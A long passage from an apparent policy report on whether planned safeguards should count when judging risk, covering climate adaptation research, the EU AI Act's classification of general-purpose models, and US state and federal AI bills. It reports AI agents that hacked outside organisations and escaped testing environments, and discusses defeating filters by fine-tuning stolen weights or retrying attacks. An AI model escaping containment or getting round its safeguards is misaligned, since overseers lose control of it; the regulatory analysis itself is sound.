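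In *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change Accounting for Adaptation Costs and Benefits*, Carleton and colleagues (2022) did this for deaths. They used death records from 40 countries to estimate how the effect of temperature varies with local climate and income, then applied the results to the rest of the world and to the future. With high emissions and no change in people's sensitivity to temperature, they projected about 221 extra deaths a year per 100,000 people by 2100. Including higher incomes and adaptation lowered the projection to 73, so e is about two thirds.

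They also counted the costs of protection, which is unusual. There is no record of global spending on shade, air conditioning and rearranged working days, so they inferred it from behaviour. If people in a slightly cooler city choose not to buy protection that people in a hotter one do buy, the protection is probably worth about what it costs. Converted into equivalent deaths, these costs are about 12 per 100,000, which brings the total burden to 85 per 100,000 and the net saving to about 62 percent.

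Hultgren, Carleton and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation*, applied similar reasoning to six staple crops, using harvest data from more than 12,600 regions that grow two thirds of the world's crop calories. They assumed that farmers with similar climates, incomes and irrigation tend to make similar decisions, which let them estimate the effect of unrecorded choices, such as a change of seed or planting date. They found that adaptation and rising incomes would offset 23 percent of global crop losses in 2050 and 34 percent by the end of the century. The 34 percent figure assumes that emissions keep rising, according to Stanford's *Climate change cuts global crop yields even when farmers adapt*.

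The benefit of adaptation varies widely by crop. By 2100 farmers would avoid 79 percent of the losses for rice, but adaptation had no statistically detectable effect on wheat. Stanford says the team also analysed adaptation costs, but the 34 percent is a share of lost harvests, so what farmers spend to save them still has to be subtracted.

Both studies combine the effects of deliberate adaptation with those of getting richer. That makes sense for a forecast of harm, but it means a regulator can't credit the whole effect to an adaptation plan. A more serious problem is that a hot city may have taken a century to become good at coping with heat, so its low death rate shows what a cool city could eventually achieve but gives little indication of how long that would take.

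### Comparing one decade with another

Burke, Zahid and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Adapting to Climate Change?*, avoided that problem by following the same places over time. They chose 21 outcomes with at least 20 years of data, including harvests, deaths, crime, civil conflict and storm damage. For outcomes that depend on temperature, they estimated how much harm an extra 1°C did in each decade. Less harm per degree in later decades would suggest that people were adapting, by whatever method.

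Sensitivity to climate fell for only six of the 21 outcomes. It rose for five, including soy and maize yields in Brazil, where extra heat did roughly twice as much damage in the 2010s as in the 1970s. For the other ten, the data were too noisy to show a change in either direction. Sensitivity could have fallen for several of these ten without being detected, so they can't be counted as failures of adaptation.

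US violent crime has become about a third less sensitive to temperature since the 1980s, but most of that improvement happened more than 20 years ago. The number of Americans killed by a very hot day fell until the 2000s and then rose again, almost to its level in the 1970s and 1980s.

France did better, taking protective measures after the deadly heat wave of 2003. By the 2010s, heat was killing far fewer people there. But France had started unusually vulnerable, and the improvement only brought it level with the rest of Europe. Catching up with neighbours by copying what they already do may be easier than getting ahead of them.

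Burke and Emerick (2016), in *Adaptation to Climate Change*, compared American farming areas that had warmed by different amounts over a long period. They concluded that long-run adaptation had offset less than half of the short-run damage from extreme heat, and more likely none of it. *Maladaptation of U.S. corn and soybeans to a changing climate* is a little more encouraging, finding that both crops have become more tolerant of heat and drought over six decades, though with trade-offs under other conditions.

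These results do not contradict Carleton's, as Burke and colleagues point out. Comparing places gives something like e, the protection people can reach once fully adjusted, while comparing decades gives something closer to q × e, the protection that has arrived so far. If e is large and q × e is small, people know how to adapt but are slow to do it, perhaps because air conditioning is expensive or because they don't realise heat is hurting them. The decade method can't measure costs, so it can't show whether more adaptation would have been worth the money.

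### Better harvests, bigger losses

Critics think Burke's team measured the wrong thing. The Breakthrough Institute's *No, Our Adaptation to Global Warming Is Not Largely Fictional* says people have adapted if outcomes do not get worse as the climate changes. By that standard, people have done well. Guided Civic Revival's *Economic development is key to addressing climate change* notes that Brazil's cereal yields have more than tripled in 50 years, even if they have become more sensitive to heat. Pielke, in *The Economics of Climate Adaptation Optimism*, credits development and adaptation with long-term gains in harvests and wealth and a long-term fall in disaster deaths.

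Both sides can be right about the same farm. Suppose a field used to yield 2 tonnes in a normal year and 10 percent less in a hot one. It now yields 6 tonnes in a normal year and 20 percent less in a hot one. The farmer's hot-year harvest has risen from 1.8 tonnes to 4.8, but the heat now destroys 1.2 tonnes instead of 0.2.

The critics' measure is better for a farmer deciding whether life has improved, but Burke's is better for a regulator deciding whether pollution is dangerous, because the regulator needs to know what difference the pollution makes. Richer farmers still lose the extra tonne, though the loss may hurt them less if they can afford it.

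### Does a promised solution weaken effort now?

The formula assumes that promising a measure does no harm if the measure never arrives. Climate researchers doubt this for carbon removal, which uses trees or machines to take carbon dioxide out of the air. If governments expect to remove a lot of carbon dioxide after 2050, they may cut emissions less today. Researchers call this "mitigation deterrence", where "mitigation" means cutting emissions.

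In the solvent tank example, suppose the company already pays for extra inspections that reduce expected injuries from 20 a year to 16. It then promises leak detectors and cancels the inspections because the detectors are coming. The detectors would prevent 90 percent of the harm, so expected injuries are now 20 × (1 − 0.9q) a year. If q is below about 0.22, that is more than 16, and the promise has made the town less safe.

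McLaren (2020) estimated in *Quantifying the Potential Scale of Mitigation Deterrence from Greenhouse Gas Removal Techniques* that deterrence could cause up to 1.4°C of additional warming. McLaren assumed how far hoped-for removal would displace emission cuts, so the estimate shows why deterrence would be serious if it happened but is not evidence that it happens.

Experiments on individuals have given mixed results. Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Learning About Carbon Dioxide Removal (CDR) on Support for Mitigation Policies*, surveyed 984 American adults. Reading about some kinds of carbon removal made people see climate change as less of a threat, which indirectly lowered their support for cutting emissions. Reading about planting forests did not. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge About Aerosol Injection Does Not Reduce Individual Mitigation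 Efforts*, found the opposite reaction to a different technology. In their experiment with more than 650 people, those who learned about cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere did more to offset emissions than those who did not, seemingly because the idea frightened them.

These experiments can't settle the matter, because the worry is mainly about governments and companies. A minister who relies on future carbon removal may be using it as an excuse for a delay that would have happened anyway. Carbon removal may also make governments willing to adopt stricter targets than they otherwise would. We can't observe what climate policy would have been over the last 20 years without it.

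Annan and Schlenker (2015), in *Federal Crop Insurance and the Disincentive to Adapt to Extreme Heat*, found that insured corn and soybeans in the United States suffered more from extreme heat than uninsured crops. A farmer whose losses are covered has less reason to pay for protection. Unlike someone counting on future carbon removal, the farmer has a contract and will almost certainly be paid. People may be less likely to forgo protection because of a vague promise of future technology, but those who rely on it will also get less help.

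One sensible precaution is to set separate targets for cutting emissions and for removing carbon, so that a country can't use hoped-for removal to excuse missing its cuts. A regulator could likewise require the company with the solvent tank to keep up its inspections until the detectors work.

### How much credit should an official give?

The English and Massachusetts audits suggest about a half as a rough starting point for q when the law requires a measure but nobody routinely inspects it. The tank needed a q × e of at least 0.75 to fall below the danger threshold, so with a q of 0.53 it would stay above the threshold even if the detectors worked perfectly.

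The starting estimate for adaptation depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. For 2100, an official could reasonably assume that adaptation will prevent about a third of crop losses and, after accounting for its costs, perhaps 60 percent of deaths from heat and cold. For the next decade or two, Burke's results support little or no extra credit for adaptation in most of the areas studied, because current damage figures already include any existing adaptation.

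Multiplying these numbers together would be a mistake. The Canadian figure, the 37 percent of sites where new habitat was at least as productive as the old, already reflects both kinds of failure, since some developers built too little habitat and some built habitat that fish did not use. Multiplying it by the English 53 percent would count missing habitat twice. The numbers also describe different things, such as features on a plan, projects that replaced what they destroyed, and lives saved.

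Applying the rate from English housebuilding to another field is riskier still. A missing bat box costs the developer nothing and buyers rarely notice, whereas a factory worker notices a missing respirator at once and may have a union to complain to. FEMA's rules for half-built levees require a local official to certify progress every year, which no English council did for hedges. An AI developer can install a misuse filter in an afternoon, but unlike a hedge, the filter will then face attackers trying to get round it. Even within English housebuilding, where the developers, laws and promises were much alike, scores ranged from 0 to 95 percent, so the average is a poor forecast for any one estate.

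An official estimating how often promised mitigation will arrive and work should therefore use records of the same kind of measure, promised by the same kind of company and checked by the same inspectors. In a few years, for example, a count of hedges and bat boxes in Maidstone would be a better guide to the next estate there than the national audit.

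## Do planned safeguards count when the EU classifies an AI model?

AI safeguards rarely have records of that kind. Developers replace their models and filters within months, and attackers change their methods just as fast, so last year's results may predict next year's poorly. EU officials avoid part of this difficulty by not counting safeguards, even ones that already work, when they decide which AI models belong in the most closely supervised class. They consider safeguards later, when they judge what a developer has done about the risk.

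### How a model enters the class

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). A system is a product, such as a program that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks, and other companies can build products on it.

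The strictest rules for models cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A systemic risk must come from the abilities of the most advanced models and be able to spread widely. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society. The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* gives the examples of a model that makes it easier to develop biological weapons and an autonomous model that people cannot control.

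A model enters the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also add a model it considers equivalent in capabilities or impact. *Article 51*, a page of the Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out both routes.

Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. A computer doing a billion billion of these a second would need almost four months to reach that total. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this threshold.

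More models will pass the threshold as computing gets cheaper. Independent experts wrote the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice for complying with the Act. They assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years. Many developers may therefore want to argue that their models don't belong in the class.

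A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. A developer may therefore have to notify the Commission before the model exists.

The EU does not ban models in this class. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

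### A way out of the class

Under *Article 52* in the European Commission's edition, a developer can send arguments with its notification to show that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of "its specific characteristics". If the Commission agrees, it no longer classifies the model as having systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) allow a developer to argue that its model used a lot of computing power but is still not among the most advanced, perhaps because the training was inefficient. The developer can support this with test results or, for an unfinished model, with forecasts of them. It has the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

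A developer could also concede that its model is highly capable but argue that safeguards, such as a filter that blocks questions about nerve gas, make it safe. In paragraph 40, the Commission rejects this argument, writing that "mitigations already or planned to be implemented are not suitable grounds" for taking a model out of the class. Such a model "still poses systemic risks", and the developer must keep assessing and reducing them. The safeguards may count towards that duty.

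The Commission classifies a model by its unmitigated risk, which is p × h in the solvent tank formula. The developer then has to work on q and e. FEMA likewise does not count a half-built levee in its finding of flood risk.

The developer's duties also continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it tells the developer. If the relevant facts later change substantially, the developer must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can reverse its decision. The dunes sagebrush lizard, by contrast, lost its protection before officials had finished their review.

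### Why even a working filter earns no credit

Counting planned safeguards would create the same loop as counting the tank's leak detectors. If a promised misuse filter took a model out of the class, the developer would no longer have an Article 55 duty to install the filter, test it or report a serious incident if it failed.

The problem is harder when a developer notifies the Commission before training starts, because every safeguard on the finished model is still a plan. The Commission would have to predict how well a filter will protect the model before either exists.

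Yet the Commission does accept forecasts of a model's capabilities. Advocate General Kokott's distinction in the Dutch nitrogen case between avoidable and unavoidable forecasts helps to explain why. The Commission needs an estimate of a model's capabilities to classify it before training ends, but it can wait to see whether the safeguards work.

Paragraph 40 is stricter than most of the rules in earlier cases because it also excludes safeguards that already exist. FEMA takes land off the high-hazard map once a levee is complete and adequate, but under paragraph 40 a model remains in the class even if its developer has already built an adequate filter.

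One justification is that an AI safeguard, unlike a concrete wall around a tank, is easy to separate from what it protects. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run the model without its filter, and the developer can switch the filter off. Developers also often keep versions of a model with few safeguards for testing, and in the Code of Practice the word "model" generally covers those versions too.

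These are good reasons to doubt a safeguard, but they don't justify disregarding every safeguard. A filter that has withstood skilled attackers for two years is better evidence of safety than a plan, yet paragraph 40 treats them alike. The Commission's best defence is that wrongly removing a dangerous model from the class is worse than wrongly keeping a safe one in it. Keeping a safe model in makes its developer pay for unnecessary tests and reports, while removing a dangerous one could mean that nobody is checking when its filter fails.

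### Would a court agree?

The Act itself does not say that safeguards are irrelevant to classification. A developer could argue that a model's trained refusal of dangerous requests is one of the model's "specific characteristics". The developer could also argue that harm is less foreseeable from a model with strong safeguards, since the Act defines systemic risk partly by "reasonably foreseeable" harm. Commenters made a similar argument about adaptation when the EPA wrote its 2009 climate finding.

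The Commission's reading is probably still better. Leading developers routinely train their models to refuse some requests and filter others. If these ordinary measures counted, a large share of the class could qualify for an exception that the Act reserves for unusual cases. Article 55 would also make little sense, because developers could avoid its duty to reduce risk by starting to carry it out.

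But paragraph 40 makes it hard for a highly capable model to qualify for the exception. In an FAQ, the European Commission says that a model might present no systemic risk "for other reasons" but gives no example. A developer might argue that its model has too few European users to affect the EU market much. But the Code lists limiting access to vetted users as a mitigation, so the Commission could reject that argument under paragraph 40 as well.

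The guidelines don't bind developers or courts, and only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a developer that disagrees with paragraph 40 would have to persuade judges that the Commission has misread Article 52.

As of early December 2026, there were no reliable reports of a developer contesting a classification and no known rulings on paragraph 40. This is weak evidence that developers accept the rule, because a dispute could remain private. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the class, but not developers' arguments or its replies to them.

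The Commission does not seem to have revised paragraph 40 either. In May 2026, its download page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025) still offered the original version. The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025, so the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) is probably mistaken in dating them to 18 July 2026.

### Does the rule discourage safer design?

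A developer might reasonably ask why it should pay for excellent safeguards if its model will be in the same class as a careless competitor's. Suppose the systemic-risk duties cost €5 million a year and a very good filter costs €3 million. If the filter took the model out of the class, the developer would save €2 million a year, but under paragraph 40 it pays for both.

The developer can't choose to do without safeguards, which weakens this objection. Article 55 requires it to reduce systemic risk, so skipping safeguards to save the €3 million could break the law. A developer that follows the Code of Practice could also have to delay its model's release, because it may not proceed while it judges the risk unacceptable.

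The Code also sets lighter requirements for some safer designs. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one whose risks it has found acceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor differences, and the developer must know of no change in its safeguards that would materially increase the risk. The developer then doesn't have to get independent outside evaluations or publish a summary of its risk report. A weaker filter could disqualify the new model, so good safeguards do reduce the developer's obligations.

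The computing threshold creates a more serious distortion, because it gives developers a clearer incentive to keep training below 10^25 operations than to remove dangerous skills. The Act presumes that a model trained above the threshold is in the class, even if its developer has removed a dangerous skill from it. A smaller model avoids the presumption even if its developer teaches it to write computer viruses. The Commission can add that model to the class, but it has to notice the danger first.

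### The hard case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and later let anyone download its weights. To limit misuse, Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent.

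It isn't obvious whether Moonshot added a safeguard or built a less capable model. The European Commission's guidelines list "data curation and processing techniques" among the evidence that can bear on a model's capabilities, but the Code's first example of a safety mitigation is "filtering and cleaning training data". The overlap is not exact, because the Code's example concerns data that might cause undesirable behavior, such as a model misreporting its own reasoning. Still, one act can fall under both descriptions, and paragraph 40 excludes only one of them.

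The most sensible solution is to judge what the finished model can do, whatever the developer's motive. The Commission should treat Kimi as a model that scores 81 percent, and should not add back 9.5 points because Moonshot removed them deliberately. Otherwise a model that never learned to hack could count as a skilled hacker if its developer had left out the lessons on purpose. (In *Eco Advocacy*, the CJEU did look at the developer's purpose when it separated standard drains from protective measures.)

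Officials also need to know how easily someone could restore the missing skill. Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of material. If a criminal could restore Kimi's hacking score with a weekend of fine-tuning, Moonshot would have blocked the skill more than removed it. If it took a large team several months, the model would be less capable in the hands of most attackers.

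The Code already requires developers who test a model to draw out its abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, with techniques such as fine-tuning. The Commission has not adopted that standard for classification, but it would be a good way to decide which safeguards count. A filter outside the model would not count, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. Trained refusals would not count if fine-tuning removed them. Gaps in the model's knowledge would count only to the extent that attackers could not fill them.

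Moonshot's change would not take Kimi out of the class under any of these approaches, assuming the model is otherwise within it. The filtered model completes only about a tenth fewer tasks than the unfiltered one, and attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 81 percent chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 96 percent of the time, which is higher than the success rate of a single attempt with the unfiltered model. This calculation is generous to the attacker, because the model may fail some tasks however often it tries. But it shows that harm can fall proportionally much less than the score.

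The Code also names four systemic risks that developers must always consider: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Removing lessons on hacking does little to reduce the other three.

A more difficult case would be a model that excels at mathematics and writing but has lost nearly all its dangerous skills, in a way that attackers cannot easily reverse. It would still match the most advanced models on general tests, so its developer would have to argue that it is highly capable but presents no systemic risk. The missing skills are better described as "specific characteristics" than as "mitigations". The Commission should be willing to accept this argument, because otherwise developers would have less reason to attempt protection that can survive the theft or release of a model's weights.

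### When everyone else adapts

The European Commission makes some allowance for adaptation by society, though not when it considers an individual model's safeguards. In its questions and answers, written while the Code was still in draft, it notes that the models in the class may change with the state of the art and with "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models". For example, if software companies use AI to fix most of their security flaws, a model that could once have caused chaos might become fairly harmless.

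The Act lets the Commission reflect this by raising the 10^25 threshold or adding other tests. The level that counts as "high-impact capabilities" also changes with the most advanced models of the day. A new model could therefore fall outside the class even though an equally capable one belonged in it three years earlier.

Raising the threshold as more capable models are released is reasonable if society has adapted, or if attackers would now choose a better model anyway, but their release does not prove either. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon can still do so after a competitor releases a better one. Before raising the threshold, the Commission should look for evidence that hospitals, software companies and other likely targets are better protected.

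The Commission can at least look at adaptation that has already happened. It can wait until the security flaws are fixed and then change the threshold for everyone, whereas EPA would have had to forecast people's responses decades ahead. This also avoids much of the loop in individual cases, because a developer can't leave the class by promising that other people will protect themselves.

According to *Recital 111*, part of the Act's introductory text, thresholds "could take into account" how a model will reach the market and how many users it may affect. The European Commission also considers the number of users, and the tools the model can use, when it decides whether to add a model that falls below the threshold.

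This creates a possible gap in paragraph 40, which covers arguments that accompany a notification. The guidelines do not extend it to reassessments, which a developer can request six months after the Commission adds its model to the class if it has new reasons. For example, the developer might have cut the number of users or removed the model's internet access. Both changes look like safeguards, but they also bear directly on the criteria the Commission used. The Commission could avoid the inconsistency by giving credit only for changes that the developer cannot easily undo.

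### What counts before release

Safeguards matter much more once a model is in the class. A developer that signs the Code commits to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. This judgment is the subject of the Code's Commitment 4. (Developers' own risk frameworks, and how well their safeguards have held, are the subject of a later section.)

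The developer first defines levels of risk for each danger, based mainly on what a model can do. It describes in advance which safeguards each level would require. Before release, it tests the model, estimates the risk, and decides whether that risk is acceptable with the safeguards in place.

Under the Code, a planned safeguard, such as a filter, is not enough to make a model's risk acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, put the safeguards in place and assess the risk again before proceeding. The same applies if the developer can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable.

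Developers must describe, in their reports to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises them), any new safeguards they intend to add as they develop the model further over the next six months. Under the Code, these plans are "subject to change". A separate part of the report covers existing safeguards and their limitations, which makes it harder for a developer to present a planned safeguard as one already in place.

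The report must also compare the risk when the safeguards are working with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. This is close to comparing residual with unmitigated risk, and it shows officials how heavily the developer relies on its safeguards. The more the developer's decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard, including against attackers who try to get around it.

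The Code also requires a safety margin. Suppose a model has an unmitigated risk of 20 and the developer's limit is 5. A filter that stops 80 percent of the harm reduces the risk to 4. If attackers then get past the filter in a tenth of the cases it used to stop, the filter prevents only 72 percent of the harm and the risk rises to 5.6. A developer with a proper margin would have rejected a risk of 4 or strengthened the filter before release.

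The margin must allow for errors in the tests, improvements in the model's capabilities and failures of the safeguards. But the Code doesn't specify its size beyond "appropriate", and each developer chooses its own limits and makes the final decision. The developer must normally give the AI Office its report by the day of release. It may deliver the full report up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim one and the office considers it to be acting in good faith. The Code does not require the office to approve the report before release.

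Outside evaluators provide a partial check. The developer must usually let qualified independent testers examine the model, and it must explain in its report how their findings affected its decision. This is more scrutiny than English councils gave to bat boxes. But the company, which wants to launch its product, still decides how much doubt about its own filter is acceptable.

A model is exempt from the Code's security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, regardless of the developer's own safeguards. This resembles EPA's futility argument, since guarding a model achieves little if criminals can get a better one free. A release such as Kimi's may therefore relax the commitment for other companies, even though the danger from hackers has not fallen.

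### A promise that closes a case

Under *Article 93* in the European Commission's edition, the Commission can give legal weight to a developer's promise. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU, the Commission may ask the developer to reduce it. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer.

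The company can offer commitments during that dialogue, and the Commission may then make them binding and declare that it has "no further grounds for action". A developer can therefore end the case by promising to install a better filter, even if the filter does not exist yet, but it could not avoid classification with the same promise.

This is less contradictory than it sounds, because the model stays in the class and the developer must still assess risks and report incidents. Closing the case means only that the Commission accepts the promised measure as a sufficient response to one concern. Making the promise binding should also raise q.

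It does not improve e, though. A company can install the filter it promised and find that attackers get past it within a day. Article 93 does not require a test of the measure, a deadline or regular reports before the Commission closes a case. It also does not specify when the Commission may reopen a case, although the guidelines do so for models that have left the class. The Commission could and should write these conditions into each decision. The American wildlife agencies' 2003 policy would be a useful template, with its timetable, measures of success and duty to reconsider a failed plan.

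The Commission has had little time to use Article 93, because its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes compliance talks with developers as the "first tool of choice". If talks fail, the AI Office can demand information, test a model, require safeguards or impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

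A first serious test came that autumn, when the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The case raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. The Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a product reaches the market, but Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from developing a model in the class.

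If the Act does apply, better containment is an obvious commitment for the companies to offer. The Commission would then have to decide how much to trust a promised new barrier when the existing ones had failed. It could keep the case open until independent testers had tried to break out of the new one.

### Terms of service are not enough

Developers face a related question about AI systems, which the Act regulates by risk rather than general capability. A system is often "high-risk" because of its intended purpose, such as choosing whom to hire. A company might therefore sell a program that can rank job applicants but forbid customers from using it for hiring.

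In its 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the Commission says that a company cannot keep a system out of the high-risk class just by excluding risky uses in its terms of service. That is sensible, because the company would be relying on its customers to read and obey the terms. This may be even less reliable than a plan to add a filter, which the company can at least install itself.

Under the draft, purpose matters for a high-risk system in a way that it does not for a general-purpose model, so a company can keep a product out of the high-risk class by building and selling it for a different use. For example, a spelling checker does not become a hiring tool just because an employer runs an application letter through it. General assistants that do both jobs well are harder to classify, and the Commission will need to look at how the company designs and advertises them as well as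 what uses it forbids. The Commission has some time to refine the draft because, as Mayer Brown explains, the 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules so that technical standards and other support could be ready first.

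## Do planned safeguards count under American AI law?

No American law requires officials to decide whether an AI model is dangerous before legal duties begin. California and New York apply their AI laws to models above a certain size. Safeguards matter later, when a developer decides whether to release a model or when somebody sues over harm the model has done or might do.

### California enforces the developer's own plan

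California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither the compute threshold nor the revenue threshold depends on safeguards, so a developer can't avoid the law by promising to add them later.

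SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

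The definition does not specify whether to judge this risk before or after safeguards, and the choice can change the answer. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance each year of helping somebody kill 1,000 people, and a filter would stop 90 percent of such attempts. The filter cuts the chance to 0.2 percent, but a successful attack still kills 1,000 people. The developer could argue that the remaining risk is no longer "material", and SB 53 sets no numerical threshold for that term.

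California's SB-53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new model before releasing it (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53*, 2025). The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies mitigations in response, and how it reviews those mitigations when deciding whether to release the model or use it extensively inside the company. The report must summarise the developer's risk assessments and their results.

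SB 53 therefore has developers look at capabilities first and mitigations second, but lets them choose their own thresholds. A California State Assembly committee wrote that an earlier version "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these plans, and the final law does not either.

SB 53 itself does not prohibit a developer from releasing a model while its filter is still a plan, but the developer must follow its own framework. Releasing the model without a working filter therefore breaks the law if the framework requires one before release, but is legal if the framework allows the developer three months after release to add it.

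SB 53 can thus turn a voluntary promise into a binding commitment, but the incentive to keep it is modest. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual sales for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

The law does less to ensure that the filter works. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, so it can't describe a planned filter as a working one. But the law doesn't require anyone independent to test the filter. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped them to address opponents' concerns, according to a later California State Assembly analysis.

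### Two attempts at a stricter test

California's legislature had passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Before releasing a large model, a developer would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties, and then take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. The bill would also have barred the developer from releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

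The bill therefore called for unmitigated risk to be assessed first and residual risk to be considered in the decision on release. A planned safeguard would not have been enough if the model was unreasonably risky without it.

Judges often explain reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, and a $3 million filter would reduce the expected damage by 90 percent. The filter would prevent $18 million of expected damage a year, so a careful developer would install it. A promise to install it next year would help the developer's case only if there was a good reason to release the model first.

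Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He did not object to judging models after safeguards.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which included a similar test. The act required large developers to implement appropriate safeguards before releasing a frontier model. It also prohibited them from releasing a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes.

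The act also required a written safety protocol, with protections that would appropriately reduce the risk "if successfully implemented". A developer could satisfy this requirement with a good plan, because the condition sets q to 1. The separate ban on unreasonably risky releases therefore mattered because it applied to the actual model the developer was about to release.

Lawmakers later removed the ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that they would amend it, and in March 2026 she signed a version that closely follows California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and keeps a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents, 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days. Officials will learn sooner that a safeguard has failed, but they can't use the original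 test to block the release of a model that lacks one.

### Congress has bills but no law

As of early December 2026, no federal law required a general finding of risk for AI models. The leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found that the calls for regulation that autumn had produced "no new laws, no real enforcement".

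Some proposals would require safeguards without any finding of risk. In July two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)). In September senators discussed a duty of care much like the one in SB 1047. Under that duty, the commerce secretary could have asked developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

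Three later bills come closer to a finding of risk. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee testing of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report:

| Bill | Who tests the model | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Failing federal safety standards, or a decision by the commerce secretary |
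| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | A government block, but no binding federal safety standards |

Each of these regulators would have to decide whether "dangerous" describes a model with its filters or without them. Testing before release favours safeguards that already work, because an evaluator can't attack a filter that is only planned. It would also matter who bears the burden of proof. Under MONITOR, a developer would probably have to persuade the regulator that its model is safe enough, much as a vape company has to persuade the FDA. A commerce secretary who blocks a model under SAFE would more likely have to justify the decision in court, as EPA must when it restricts a chemical.

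The SAFE draft would give the secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem. Until those measures take effect, officials considering a new model should treat them as future safeguards.

Anthropic had circulated a narrower draft in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), which relays a Politico report, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today.

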